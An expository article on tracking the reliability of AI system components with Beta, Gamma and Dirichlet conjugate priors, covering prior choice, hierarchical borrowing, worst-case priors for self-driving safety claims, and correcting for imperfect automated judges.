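# Tracking the competence of AI modules with Beta and Gamma priors when performance changes

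## What a competence estimate is and how it is updated

Many AI systems divide work among several components. A coding assistant, for example, may contain a model that writes code, an agent that looks up similar examples, a scanner that flags security faults, a program that runs the tests, and a controller that decides which of these to call next. When two components can do the same job, the controller has to learn from their results which one to rely on. It does this by keeping a competence estimate for each component, which tracks how likely the component is to succeed on its next task and how uncertain that likelihood is. A common method stores two numbers per component and does one addition per result.

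Here, a module is any component whose results can be scored separately, such as a model, an agent, a tool, a classifier or a sensor. Its competence, written θ (theta), is the probability that it succeeds on the next task of a stated kind. Each kind of task needs its own estimate because a model that is right 95% of the time on invoices may be right half the time on contracts, and a single figure for both would not describe its accuracy on either. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a study of systems built from several language-model agents, gives each agent a separate probability of failure on each kind of task.

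Some modules need a measure other than success or failure. For a module that runs continuously, such as a monitoring service, the natural measure is the failure rate λ (lambda), the expected number of failures per hour or other unit of exposure. For a module that outputs numbers, such as a sensor, the natural measure is precision, which is one divided by the variance of the module's errors.

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for leaving the language models as they are and giving the controller a small set of explicit beliefs, including beliefs about how reliable each agent is. This is partly because maintaining such beliefs inside a large language model still takes too much computation to be practical. A model's word-by-word probabilities are also no substitute, since a model can assign a very high probability to its next word when it is quite unclear whether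 the task will succeed. They also want the beliefs to take little time and memory compared with the models themselves, which rules out rereading the full history at every step. This is more a design argument than a measured result. They concede that there is little evidence that prompt-based controllers, the current default, suffer from the lack of explicit probabilities, especially on short tasks where mistakes are easy to fix.

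Working systems do keep such records, though. *MDForge* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that designs simulations of molecules. Three specialist agents criticise each design before a compute-intensive run and again after it. Each specialist's reputation starts as a Beta(1, 1) distribution (explained below) and rises when the evidence after the run supports the specialist's earlier verdict. The system weights each specialist's opinion by the mean of its distribution. On one benchmark, removing the debate between specialists cut the rank correlation between predicted and measured binding strengths from 0.56 to 0.33. This removed the specialists as well as their reputations, so the result doesn't show how much the weighting contributes.

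### Where the method comes from

Bayesian statistics describes what one knows about an unknown quantity by a probability distribution. The prior is the distribution before any results come in. The likelihood is the probability of the observed results under each possible value of the quantity. The posterior is the distribution after the results, and Bayes' theorem makes it proportional to the product of the other two:

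$$p(\theta\mid\text{results})\;\propto\;p(\text{results}\mid\theta)\;p(\theta)$$

Turning "proportional to" into "equal to" requires dividing by an integral over all values of θ, and for most combinations of prior and likelihood that integral has no closed form. A controller would have to approximate it numerically after every task, for every module. A conjugate prior makes this approximation unnecessary. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) gives the standard definition, in which a family of priors is conjugate to a likelihood if every prior in the family leads to a posterior in the same family. The integral is then already known, and updating requires only arithmetic on the family's parameters.

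In *The Early Statistical Years*, a conversation with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, Fienberg (2008) dates special cases of the idea to the nineteenth century or earlier. Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed the general method at Harvard Business School. Even statisticians who sympathised with the Bayesian view thought it too complicated to use, Raiffa recalled in *Decision Analysis* (2002), and he and Schlaifer set out to prove them wrong.

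Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, wanted a family of priors that was easy to update, rich enough to express what a decision maker believes, and governed by parameters that a person could interpret. They constructed it by taking the formula for the likelihood and treating the observed counts as fixed parameters and the unknown quantity as the variable.

Four decades later, *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) applied the same arithmetic to trust between agents in online commerce, where strangers rate each other after a transaction. The method counts the positive and negative feedback about a trader, adds one to each count, and uses the totals as the parameters of a Beta distribution. Seven good outcomes and one bad one give Beta(8, 2), with an expected value of 0.8. (Jøsang and Ismail call 0.8 the most likely value, but it is the mean,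 and the distribution peaks at 0.875.) A half-satisfied customer can report half a unit of positive feedback and half a unit of negative. Reports from several raters can be added in any order, provided that none is counted twice. Jøsang and Ismail also proposed a forgetting factor that reduces the weight of old feedback. The same formulas apply unchanged when a controller tracks modules instead of a marketplace tracking traders.

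### The Beta update

The Beta distribution covers the interval from 0 to 1, which makes it a natural description of an unknown probability. Two positive parameters, α and β, set its shape. Suppose a module with prior Beta(α, β) goes on to have s successes and f failures:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{prior:}\quad & p(\theta)\;\propto\;\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}\\
\text{likelihood:}\quad & p(s,f\mid\theta)\;\propto\;\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{f}\\
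\text{posterior:}\quad & p(\theta\mid s,f)\;\propto\;\theta^{\alpha+s-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta+f-1}
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line has the same form as the first, with α + s in place of α and β + f in place of β, so Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + s, β + f). Because observed successes are added to α and failures to β, the two parameters can be read as successes and failures already seen, and are called pseudo-counts. Their sum before any data, α + β, is the prior strength, meaning the number of observations the prior counts as. Jøsang and Ismail, like Wang and colleagues, start from the flat distribution Beta(1, 1), which has a prior strength of two.

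The mean and variance of the distribution follow from the two parameters:

$$\text{mean}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},\qquad\text{variance}=\frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}$$

The mean is also the probability that the module succeeds on its next task. If we knew θ, that probability would be θ. Since we don't, we average θ over the posterior, which gives the mean. This applies to a single task, and squaring the mean does not give the probability of two successes in a row. For a module at Beta(1, 1), the probability of one success is 1/2, but the probability of two in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, not 1/4, because the first success raises the estimate to 2/3.

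With n = s + f results, the posterior mean splits into two parts, as Sosa and colleagues show:

$$\frac{\alpha+s}{\alpha+\beta+n}\;=\;\frac{\alpha+\beta}{\alpha+\beta+n}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\;+\;\frac{n}{\alpha+\beta+n}\cdot\frac{s}{n}$$

The updated estimate is an average of the prior mean and the observed success rate, weighted by the prior strength and the number of results, respectively. A prior worth ten observations has half the weight after ten results and about 1% after a thousand.

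An example in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) is small enough to follow by hand. It concerns a link between two agents, one that analyses documents and one that researches topics. The prior is Beta(1.4, 0.6), so the mean is 0.7 and the strength is two observations. Two successes lift the mean to 0.800 and then 0.850, a failure drops it to 0.680, and another success brings it to 0.733. The swings are large because the prior is weak and each early result counts for a good deal. After nine results, eight of them successes, the mean is 0.855 and the data carry 9/11 of the weight, about 82%. (The accompanying text puts the count at ten, but the figures are those for nine.)

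For example, suppose module A is a classifier that starts at Beta(1, 1). It gets 190 of its first 200 tasks right and 10 wrong, which takes it to Beta(191, 11). The mean is 191/202 = 0.946, slightly below the observed rate of 0.950, because the prior, whose mean is 0.5, still has about 1% of the weight. The variance is 191 × 11 / (202² × 203), or about 0.00025, so the standard deviation is 0.016. Two standard deviations either side of the mean give a range from about 0.91 to 0.98. So 200 results are enough to distinguish A from a module that is right 80% of the time, but not to determine whether A is better than one that is right 93% of the time.

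### The Gamma updates

A failure rate can be any positive number, so it needs a different distribution, and the Gamma is the conjugate choice. In the shape-rate form, Gamma(a, b) has a density proportional to λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ), a mean of a/b and a variance of a/b². Some software takes 1/b as the second argument instead of b, and confusing the two gives wrong results without an error message.

If failures arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of k failures in an exposure of T hours is proportional to λ^k · e^(−λT). Multiplying by the prior and collecting the exponents gives

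$$\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}\cdot\lambda^{k}e^{-\lambda T}\;=\;\lambda^{a+k-1}e^{-(b+T)\lambda}$$

so Gamma(a, b) becomes Gamma(a + k, b + T). The first parameter counts failures and the second counts hours. The mean is again a weighted average of the prior mean a/b and the observed rate k/T. As the consultant John D. Cook explains in a series of posts that includes *Posterior variance*, the weights are now amounts of time, b and T, where the Beta case had numbers of results.

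Module B, a service that runs around the clock, starts at Gamma(1, 100 hours), as though it had already been seen to fail once in 100 hours. It then fails once in 900 hours of real operation, which updates the estimate to Gamma(2, 1000 hours). The mean is now 2/1000 = 0.002 failures per hour, with a standard deviation of about 0.0014. The observed rate is 1/900, or about 0.0011. The prior has only a tenth of the weight but nearly doubles the estimate, because its mean of 0.01 is nine times the observed rate. This is hard to avoid when failures are rare, because the one imaginary failure in the prior counts as much as the one real failure in the data.

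The same two numbers also give the probability of running for t hours without a failure. For a given failure rate λ, this probability is e^(−λt), and averaging it over Gamma(a, b) gives (b/(b + t))^a. For B and the next 100 hours, that is (1000/1100)², or about 0.83.

Precision is updated in much the same way. Suppose a module's numerical errors e follow a normal distribution around zero with unknown precision τ (tau). The likelihood of n errors is proportional to τ^(n/2) · e^(−½τΣe²), where Σe² is the sum of the squared errors. Collecting exponents as before turns a Gamma(a, b) prior into a Gamma(a + n/2, b + ½Σe²) posterior. Each new error adds one half to the first parameter and half its own square to the second. Raiffa and Schlaifer write the same rule in terms of the number of errors and their average square.

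For example, errors of 1, −2 and 1 have squares that sum to 6, so they update Gamma(1, 1) to Gamma(2.5, 4), and the mean precision falls from 1 to 0.625. The error of −2 contributes 2 of the 3 units added to the second parameter. One large miss can therefore change a precision estimate a lot, whereas a failure in the Beta update adds exactly one to β however bad the failure was. The Gamma update measures errors around zero, which means it uses their distance from the truth rather than from the module's own average. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high will therefore get a low precision, even though its errors are perfectly repeatable.

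### Why it suits a running system

Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote for people analysing business decisions, but their arithmetic also suits software that receives results continuously. The controller stores two numbers for each module and kind of task, so neither the memory it needs nor the time per update grows with the number of past results. The posterior after one task serves as the prior for the next, so updating after each result gives the same posterior as processing the whole log at once. Two controllers that have recorded the same module's results on separate tasks can also combine their estimates by adding their counts, as long as they include the shared prior only once.

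The controller may also check the estimate at any time. In classical statistics, the rule for stopping can change the result of a test. Raiffa and Schlaifer take ten trials in which only the third and the last were successes, and test whether the true success rate is at least one half. If the experimenter had planned on ten trials, the classical test gives a probability of 0.0547, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. If the plan was to stop at the second success, the same results give 0.0195, which is significant. The Bayesian posterior is the same under both plans, provided that the decision to stop depended on θ only through the results. A controller that checks its modules at irregular moments needs this property because it has no planned sample size.

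The two stored numbers also determine the variance, so tracking uncertainty requires no extra data. The variance usually shrinks as results come in, but it can grow. If module A, at Beta(191, 11), fails its next task, its standard deviation rises from 0.0159 to 0.0165. Cook shows that a success always narrows a Beta distribution if β is no more than twice α, and by symmetry a failure always does so if α is no more than twice β. A module with a strong record is far outside that second range, so a failure both lowers its estimate and makes it less certain. The variance of the failure rate always rises after a failure and falls after an hour without one.

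This arithmetic assumes that the module is stationary, meaning that its competence on the stated kind of task does not change over time. Raiffa and Schlaifer make this assumption by considering only processes whose results are independent and follow one fixed distribution. The plain posterior, which gives every past result equal weight, is correct only if the module is stationary. The controller cannot detect a change in competence from the posterior's two numbers, because they do not depend on the order in which results arrived. For example, A's posterior is Beta(191, 11) whether its ten failures fell at random among its 200 tasks or all came in the last ten. In both cases, the controller puts A's chance of success on the next task at 0.946.

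## Choosing what to count, the model and the prior

Before the first result arrives, someone has to decide what the controller will count, which distribution the counts will update, and what values that distribution will start with. A bad choice won't stop the calculation from running, so mistakes are easy to miss.

### What counts as a result and as a success

The Beta update treats results as independent once θ is fixed, so each observation should be a piece of work whose outcome doesn't depend on the previous one. For a language model, this usually means a whole task. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability over tasks, each of which may take several prompts, because prompts within a conversation depend on one another. If the controller counted prompts, it would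 record ten attempts at one hopeless task as ten failures. The paper's definition also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, which excludes agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

For a module inside a control loop, the natural unit to count is one decision. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study monitors that can override a self-driving vehicle's planned movement. They count each decision a monitor makes about whether to intervene, not each camera image it receives.

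Success also needs a written rule. The system in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* saves time by guessing what one agent will output and starting the next agent on the guess. Here θ is the probability that the guess is usable. A guess succeeds if it matches the real output exactly or if an automatic test finds that the two mean the same thing, which for text requires a similarity score of at least 0.95. A third test checks whether the second agent's work is acceptable despite a wrong guess, but it runs only offline because it requires doing that work again. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 would raise θ without any change in the agents. So a competence estimate always describes a module together with the test used to judge it, and that test can also be wrong.

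If a monitor brakes and no accident follows, the outcome doesn't show whether there would have been an accident without braking. Salako and Muhammad solve this by taking the data from just before the intervention and simulating what would have happened without it. Scoring only the cases in which the monitor did nothing could count missed hazards but no false alarms, which would make an overcautious monitor look better than it is.

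### One estimate per module or one per kind of task

A single estimate per module is accurate only for the mix of tasks that produced it. The model in the earlier example, which is right on 95% of invoices and half of contracts, has an overall success rate of 0.86 if 80% of its work is invoices and 0.59 if 80% is contracts. Reliability engineers call this mix the operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate each kind of task separately and then average the estimates, weighted by the profile, so only the weights need updating when the mix changes.

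Splitting an agent's results by type of task leaves less data for each estimate. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) analysed published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as payments, music and phone contacts. Each agent attempted 168 tasks across seven apps, or about 24 per app. If an agent succeeds on half its tasks and the prior is Beta(1, 1), the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.038 with all 168 results together but 0.096 for a single app, about two and a half times as large.

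Splitting still raised the success rate, from 48.8% of tasks with the best agent overall to 54.2% with the best agent for each app. But Xia and Wang used the same results to pick the best agents and to measure them. With only 24 tasks per app, the highest of 14 success rates will usually overstate that agent's ability, so part of the gain may be luck. On a harder set of tasks, splitting raised the average score by only one percentage point.

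Papamarkou and colleagues describe a router that models each agent's probability of success as a function of the task's features, instead of using separate categories. Every result then informs predictions for similar tasks, but such a model generally can't be updated by adding counts.

### Which distribution to use

The form of the log mostly settles the choice of model:

| What the log records | Quantity to estimate | Prior | Update |
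|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on each task | Success probability θ | Beta(α, β) | Add successes to α and failures to β |
| Failures over time or distance | Failure rate λ | Gamma(a, b) | Add failures to a and exposure to b |
| The size of each numerical error | Precision τ | Gamma(a, b) | Add ½ to a and half the squared error to b |
| One of several outcomes per task | Probability of each outcome | Dirichlet | Add one to the count for that outcome |

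The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta to more than two outcomes by keeping one pseudo-count for each.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, supply cases for several rows of this table. They describe how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, though they chose the numbers in their examples for clarity over realism. One example has three obstacle sensors that miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 staged encounters. Each encounter is a pass or a fail, so the Beta applies. A uniform prior gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, or about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. (One passage prints them ten times too small.)

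The vehicle brakes if at least two of the three sensors detect the obstacle. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that two or more miss it is about 1 in 90,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the system only as a whole would take around 100,000 faultless stops, 100 times as many encounters as testing the sensors separately. This is a strong reason to score modules separately, but the advantage disappears if the same fog blinds all three sensors.

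Lane keeping runs continuously and has no separate tasks to pass or fail, so the Gamma applies. In Werling and colleagues' example, 2,000 hours of driving produce no failures. They start from a prior that is uniform over all positive rates, which corresponds to Gamma(1, 0), as if one failure had already occurred in zero hours. This isn't a proper distribution, because the area under it is infinite, but it becomes one as soon as any hours are added. The posterior is Gamma(1, 2000 hours), with a mean of

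$$\frac{0+1}{2000\text{ hours}}=0.0005\text{ failures per hour}.$$

(They print the second parameter as 1, but their formula for the mean uses the 2,000 hours.) The posterior also gives a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.0015 per hour. The observed rate is zero, which is implausible as the true rate, and the single failure in the estimate comes entirely from the prior.

Numerical outputs often need two models. Werling and colleagues use a normal distribution for many sensor errors because such errors combine many small influences. For errors centred on zero, this leads to a Gamma prior on precision. But they suggest treating very large errors as failures. Suppose a distance sensor starts at Gamma(1, 1) and makes nine errors of one metre. Its mean precision is then 5.5/5.5 = 1. A tenth error, of ten metres, cuts it to 6/55.5, or 0.11, which fits neither the nine ordinary errors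 nor the large one. If the controller instead counts very large errors as failures in a separate Beta estimate, the Gamma estimate still describes the size of ordinary errors, and the Beta estimate describes how often the sensor fails.

The Dirichlet suits logs in which different failures have different consequences. In an illustrative log from Salako and Muhammad, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, of which 49,996 are correct, two are false alarms and two are missed hazards. With a prior of one pseudo-count per outcome, the posterior is Dirichlet(49997, 3, 3), and the probability of a missed hazard is 3/50,003, or about 0.00006. That prior favours failure over success, because it puts the prior probability of success at 1/3 with three outcomes, and would put it at 1/10 with nine kinds of failure. Starting from (1, ½, ½) instead keeps the prior on success uniform.

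### Choosing a prior

A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), is still a common default. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), for example, language-model agents negotiate repeatedly and count favourable and unfavourable events in the public transcript. Ordinary code then turns the counts into trust scores that start at 0.5. The main alternative is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which comes from a general rule designed to give the same conclusions whether one works with probabilities or another scale, such as odds.

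The uniform and Jeffreys priors give similar estimates once both successes and failures are plentiful. After 50 failures in 1,000 tasks, the estimated failure probability is 0.0509 with the uniform prior and 0.0504 with the Jeffreys prior. After no failures in 1,000 tasks, the estimates are 0.0010 and 0.0005, which differ by a factor of two even though both priors are meant to assume almost nothing.

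An informed prior starts from an actual expectation about the module, and it needs a strength as well as a mean. The table shows the estimate for three priors as the same results arrive:

| Prior | Before any results | After 1 failure | After 5 failures | After 45 further successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.143 | 0.885 |
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0.600 | 0.900 |
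| Beta(90, 10) | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.857 | 0.900 |

A stronger prior reduces how far the estimated competence falls after failures, but not how many successes it needs to recover. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but five failures lower the first mean by 30 percentage points and the second by about four. Both then need 45 successes to return to 0.9, because at that level nine successes offset one failure, whatever the prior's strength.

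The smaller drop is justified if the 100 pseudo-counts stand for 100 real tests of this module on this kind of task, but it hides a problem if they express a developer's optimism. A module with a true competence of 0.9 would fail all five tasks in only one of 100,000 runs of five, so a bad prior is a more likely explanation than bad luck.

*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* sets the prior mean from the structure of the task. If the first agent always produces output and the second tolerates small variations in it, the mean is 0.9. If the first agent produces a list, the mean is 0.7, because guessing the first item usually helps. The mean is 0.5 for highly variable output, 1/k for a router that picks one of k paths, and 0.1 to 0.2 for a rare trigger. The 1/k value is calculated by assuming that all paths are equally likely. The other values are the designer's judgement,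 and the method replaces them with logged results where enough history exists.

The prior always has a strength of two observations. With a strength of zero, a failure on the first attempt would put the estimate at 0, and the system would never try that guess again. With a strength of 100, it would take about 100 results to move the estimate much, which is too slow when developers keep editing prompts and replacing models. These are reasons to choose a small positive number, but not two specifically, since a strength of one would also keep the estimate above 0 after a first failure.

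The paper's example, which the previous section introduced, starts at Beta(1.4, 0.6). The last two columns below rerun the same results with stronger priors:

| Results so far | α | β | Mean, strength 2 | Mean, strength 10 | Mean, strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Success | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.800 | 0.727 | 0.703 |
| Second success | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.850 | 0.750 | 0.706 |
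| Failure | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.680 | 0.692 | 0.699 |
| Third success | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.733 | 0.714 | 0.702 |
| Five more successes | 9.4 | 1.6 | 0.855 | 0.789 | 0.716 |

A strength of two produces the large swings already described. Eight successes in nine attempts barely move the estimate when the strength is 100. A strength of ten looks like a reasonable compromise for these nine results, but the right strength depends on how much one trusts the 0.7.

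### Borrowing from similar modules

A new module has no record, but similar modules may have one. A hierarchical model uses their records to set the prior. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply it to related kinds of task within one language model, such as coding in Python and coding in C++, and the same mathematics works for related modules. Each one's competence comes from a shared distribution:

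$$\theta_j\sim\text{Beta}\big(\mu\nu,\;(1-\mu)\nu\big)$$

Here μ is the average competence of the group and ν is the prior strength. The model estimates both from the whole group's results. A newcomer's estimate starts close to the group average. The more the members differ in performance, the smaller ν is and the sooner the newcomer's own results outweigh that average.

If the group gives μ = 0.8 and ν = 20, a new module starts at Beta(16, 4). After one success in three tasks, its estimate is 17/23, or 0.74, compared with 0.33 from its own record alone. After 100 successes in 300 tasks, the estimate is 116/320, or 0.36, and the group prior has little effect. Estimating μ and ν is more complicated than counting because it requires numerical integration. A practical compromise is to re-estimate them occasionally offline and use ordinary counting in between. Other systems build the prior from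 remembered results on similar tasks.

Xia and Wang use a simpler method of borrowing, counting each result on a related skill as a tenth of a direct result. In simulations with one result per agent and skill, this reduced the average gap between the chosen agent's competence and the best agent's from 0.176 to 0.107. When the supposedly related skills were unrelated, borrowing made the choices slightly worse.

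Their formula has no prior, so an agent that has never attempted a skill can get an estimate of 1.0 from one success on a related skill, which counts as 0.1 successes in 0.1 attempts. They show that an attacker can exploit this. Adding the two pseudo-counts of a uniform prior lowers the estimate to 1.1/2.1, or 0.52. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) avoids the problem by not counting evidence from one skill toward another, so an agent trusted in coding starts at a neutral 0.5 on its first medical task. This protects against inflated reputations but discards useful evidence when skills are related.

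### When there are few failures or none

The more reliable a module is, the fewer failures there are to learn from, and the more the answer depends on the prior. One response is to use a set of priors and report the range of answers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads three times in ten. A Beta(2, 2) prior gives an estimate of 0.36. If α and β may each lie anywhere between 1 and 3, the estimate lies between 0.29 and 0.43. (They print 0.31 to 0.38, which is too narrow.)

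In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior compatible with them, and reports the result under the least favourable one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this method to self-driving vehicles, treating each mile as a trial that either does or doesn't involve a fatality. They argue that an assessor who picks a complete distribution for convenience adds unjustified assumptions, which can largely determine the conclusion when failures are rare.

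Their assessor believes, with confidence w, that the fatality rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The assessor also accepts that no vehicle can have a rate below some tiny minimum. The question is how many fatality-free miles n would justify claiming that the rate is at most p, where p is less demanding than ε. The worst compatible prior has only two points. It puts probability w exactly at ε, because among vehicles that meet the goal, these are the least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the rest just above p, because among vehicles that miss the claim, these are the most likely to produce one. The odds that the claim is true are then approximately

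$$\frac{w}{1-w}\;e^{\,n(p-\varepsilon)}.$$

Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Zhao and colleagues take this rate as p and set the goal ε at a hundredth of it. Reaching 95% confidence means reaching odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the goal has odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence must multiply the odds by 2.1, which takes 69 million fatality-free miles. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. The classical calculation, which uses no prior beliefs, requires 275 million miles, and a uniform prior gives almost the same figure.

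Worst-case reasoning can therefore require less testing than the standard method, if the prior belief is strong and justified. But no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it. The worst prior also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for this claim gives too optimistic an answer when reused to calculate the expected fatality rate.

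The method also applies when a new version replaces an old one. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that version B is at least as safe, B needs no further testing. At 99% certainty, B needs 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than twice what A needed, because the assessor started with 90% confidence that A met the engineering goal but has only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A.

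### Logs that don't record the type of failure

A conservative prior doesn't help if the log leaves out important information. Salako and Muhammad compare two assessors of the same monitor. One knows whether each failure was a false alarm or a missed hazard, and the other knows only that a failure occurred. As long as there are no failures, both need the same number of correct decisions to reach 95% confidence, but after a single failure their conclusions can differ greatly.

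Suppose the assessors believe that the monitor's total failure probability can't be zero, but allow that one kind of failure might be impossible. Suppose the monitor then gives a false alarm. Under the worst prior, every monitor good enough to pass is of a type that never gives false alarms. The false alarm rules them all out, so confidence that the monitor is good enough drops to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. An assessor whose log doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure can't rule them out, and calculates that a finite run of successes will bring confidence back to 95%.

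If the assessors can instead justify a small minimum probability for each kind of failure, they can always regain confidence, but their answers still differ greatly. When the failure follows about 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor who knows its type needs about 10 trillion more, roughly a thousand times as many as the assessor with the less detailed log calculates. The second assessor's answer is dangerously optimistic despite the attempt at caution, because a worst-case result is the worst case only for the evidence and model used to derive it.

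These figures come from extreme priors and very demanding targets, and ordinary monitors may behave very differently. The Dirichlet update wouldn't reveal the problem, because it assumes that the split between kinds of failure carries no information about their total. Two false alarms and two missed hazards therefore give the same estimate of overall success as four false alarms. If the failure types weren't recorded, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the worst-case confidence for every possible split and reporting the lowest. That figure is zero when one kind of failure might be impossible, so it is better to record the types from the start.

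### Whether worst-case priors ask too much

An obvious objection is that nobody could do this much testing, so a method that requires it can't help someone who has to decide. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, 43 fatalities have occurred and the claim is that the fatality rate is 20% below that of human drivers. Supporting that claim takes 6.4 billion miles of driving with a uniform prior and 79 billion with the worst-case prior. Waymo, which has the best-known self-driving programme, had driven a little over 20 million miles when they wrote.

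Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too strict to verify, but a uniform prior doesn't make those targets feasible either. They note that less demanding targets are within reach. An assessor who is already 90% confident that a system meets a goal of one failure per 10,000 miles needs about 830 failure-free miles to support a claim of one per 1,000, compared with about 3,000 by the classical method. Salako and Muhammad add that an assessor can narrow the set of priors by gathering more evidence before operation, such as test results or the records of comparable systems. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that as the stated beliefs approach a complete Beta prior, the worst-case answer approaches the ordinary Beta answer.

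The reply works only if the assessor can defend the strong starting belief, because much of the reduction from 275 million miles to 69 million comes from that initial 90%. This level of caution is unnecessary for a controller deciding which of two models should summarise a document, since a wrong choice produces one poor summary and the next result corrects the estimate, but it is worth the effort for a module whose first serious failure would be unacceptable.

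## Checking the assumptions behind the update

Adding up successes and failures gives the right answer under four assumptions. First, the results are exchangeable, so their order carries no information. Second, they are independent once θ is fixed. Third, the judge, which decides whether a result counts as a success, makes no mistakes. Fourth, past tasks came from the same mix as future ones. The posterior narrows as results accumulate whether or not these assumptions hold, so a small variance is not evidence that they do.

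### When order carries information

A sequence of results is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability. Such results can still be dependent. A first success can make a second more likely, even though a success followed by a failure is as probable as a failure followed by a success. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence of successes and failures behaves as if the results were independent given an unknown success probability θ. If the order of results carries no information, a controller can store only the numbers of successes and failures without losing information about θ.

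When failures come in streaks, the plain posterior misses how the chance of success depends on the previous result. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model streaks using the overall probability of failure, x, and the probability of failure just after another failure, λ. (This λ is not the failure rate from earlier.) Suppose x = 0.05 and λ = 0.3. For the overall rate to stay at 5%, the probability of a failure after a success must be 0.7 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.037. The module's chance of success is then 0.70 just after a failure and 0.96 just after a success. The plain posterior converges to 0.95, which is the correct long-run average but too high after a failure and slightly too low after a success.

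Their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), gives several causes of streaks. A failure can corrupt the software's internal state, so the next run fails too. Conditions can get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather. Similar inputs can also arrive one after another and all trigger the same fault.

### Wrongly judged results

Let p be the judge's false-positive rate, the probability that it passes a failed task, and q its false-negative rate, the probability that it fails a successful one. The proportion of tasks that the judge passes is then

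$$(1-q)\,\theta+p\,(1-\theta)\;=\;(1-p-q)\,\theta+p,$$

and the posterior converges to this judged rate instead of θ. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.05, a true competence of 0.6 reads as 0.65 and a true 0.9 reads as 0.875. The two kinds of error cancel at θ = p/(p + q), here 0.8. As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out, such a judge overrates modules below that level and underrates modules above it.

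In *Training-Free Agentic AI*, Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2026) feed a judge's verdicts into Beta counts to decide which of 16 agents to call. Each wrong verdict matters less as evidence accumulates, so they argue that occasional ones do little harm. But new wrong verdicts keep arriving at the same rate, so their combined effect does not fade, and the paper's own theorem contains the formula above. In the example with θ = 0.6, the posterior is typically centred near 0.65. The truth is about one standard deviation from that centre after 100 tasks, when the standard deviation is 0.048, and ten standard deviations away after 10,000 tasks, when it is 0.005.

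If p and q are known, solving for θ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical screening tests:

$$\theta=\frac{\text{judged rate}-p}{1-p-q}$$

The controller can keep counting verdicts as before and convert the estimate whenever it needs one. If the judge passes 650 of 1,000 tasks, the judged rate of 0.65 converts to a corrected rate of 0.60. The standard deviation grows from 0.015 to 0.020 because it is also divided by 0.75. With p = q = 0.4, it would grow fivefold. The corrected rate can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, a judged rate of 0.15 converts to −0.07, because of either chance or a wrong value for p.

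If p and q are unknown, they can't be determined from verdicts alone, however many there are, because different combinations of p, q and θ give the same judged rate. A judged rate of 0.65 could come from a θ of 0.65 with a perfect judge, a θ of 0.60 with the judge above, or a θ of 0.72 with a judge that never passes bad work but rejects a tenth of good work. Somebody has to check some of the work by hand to estimate p and q.

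Lee and colleagues derive how precise the corrected estimate can be with a given number of hand-labelled cases. In this example, their formula gives a standard deviation of at least 0.028 with 100 true successes and 100 true failures, however many tasks the judge scores. Grading 316 tasks by hand would be equally precise, so the judge reduces the labelling by about a third. But when Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better, estimating directly from the human labels was more precise than using any of the judges. A judge is more useful if one set of labelled cases can serve many modules, but that requires it to make the same errors on all of them.

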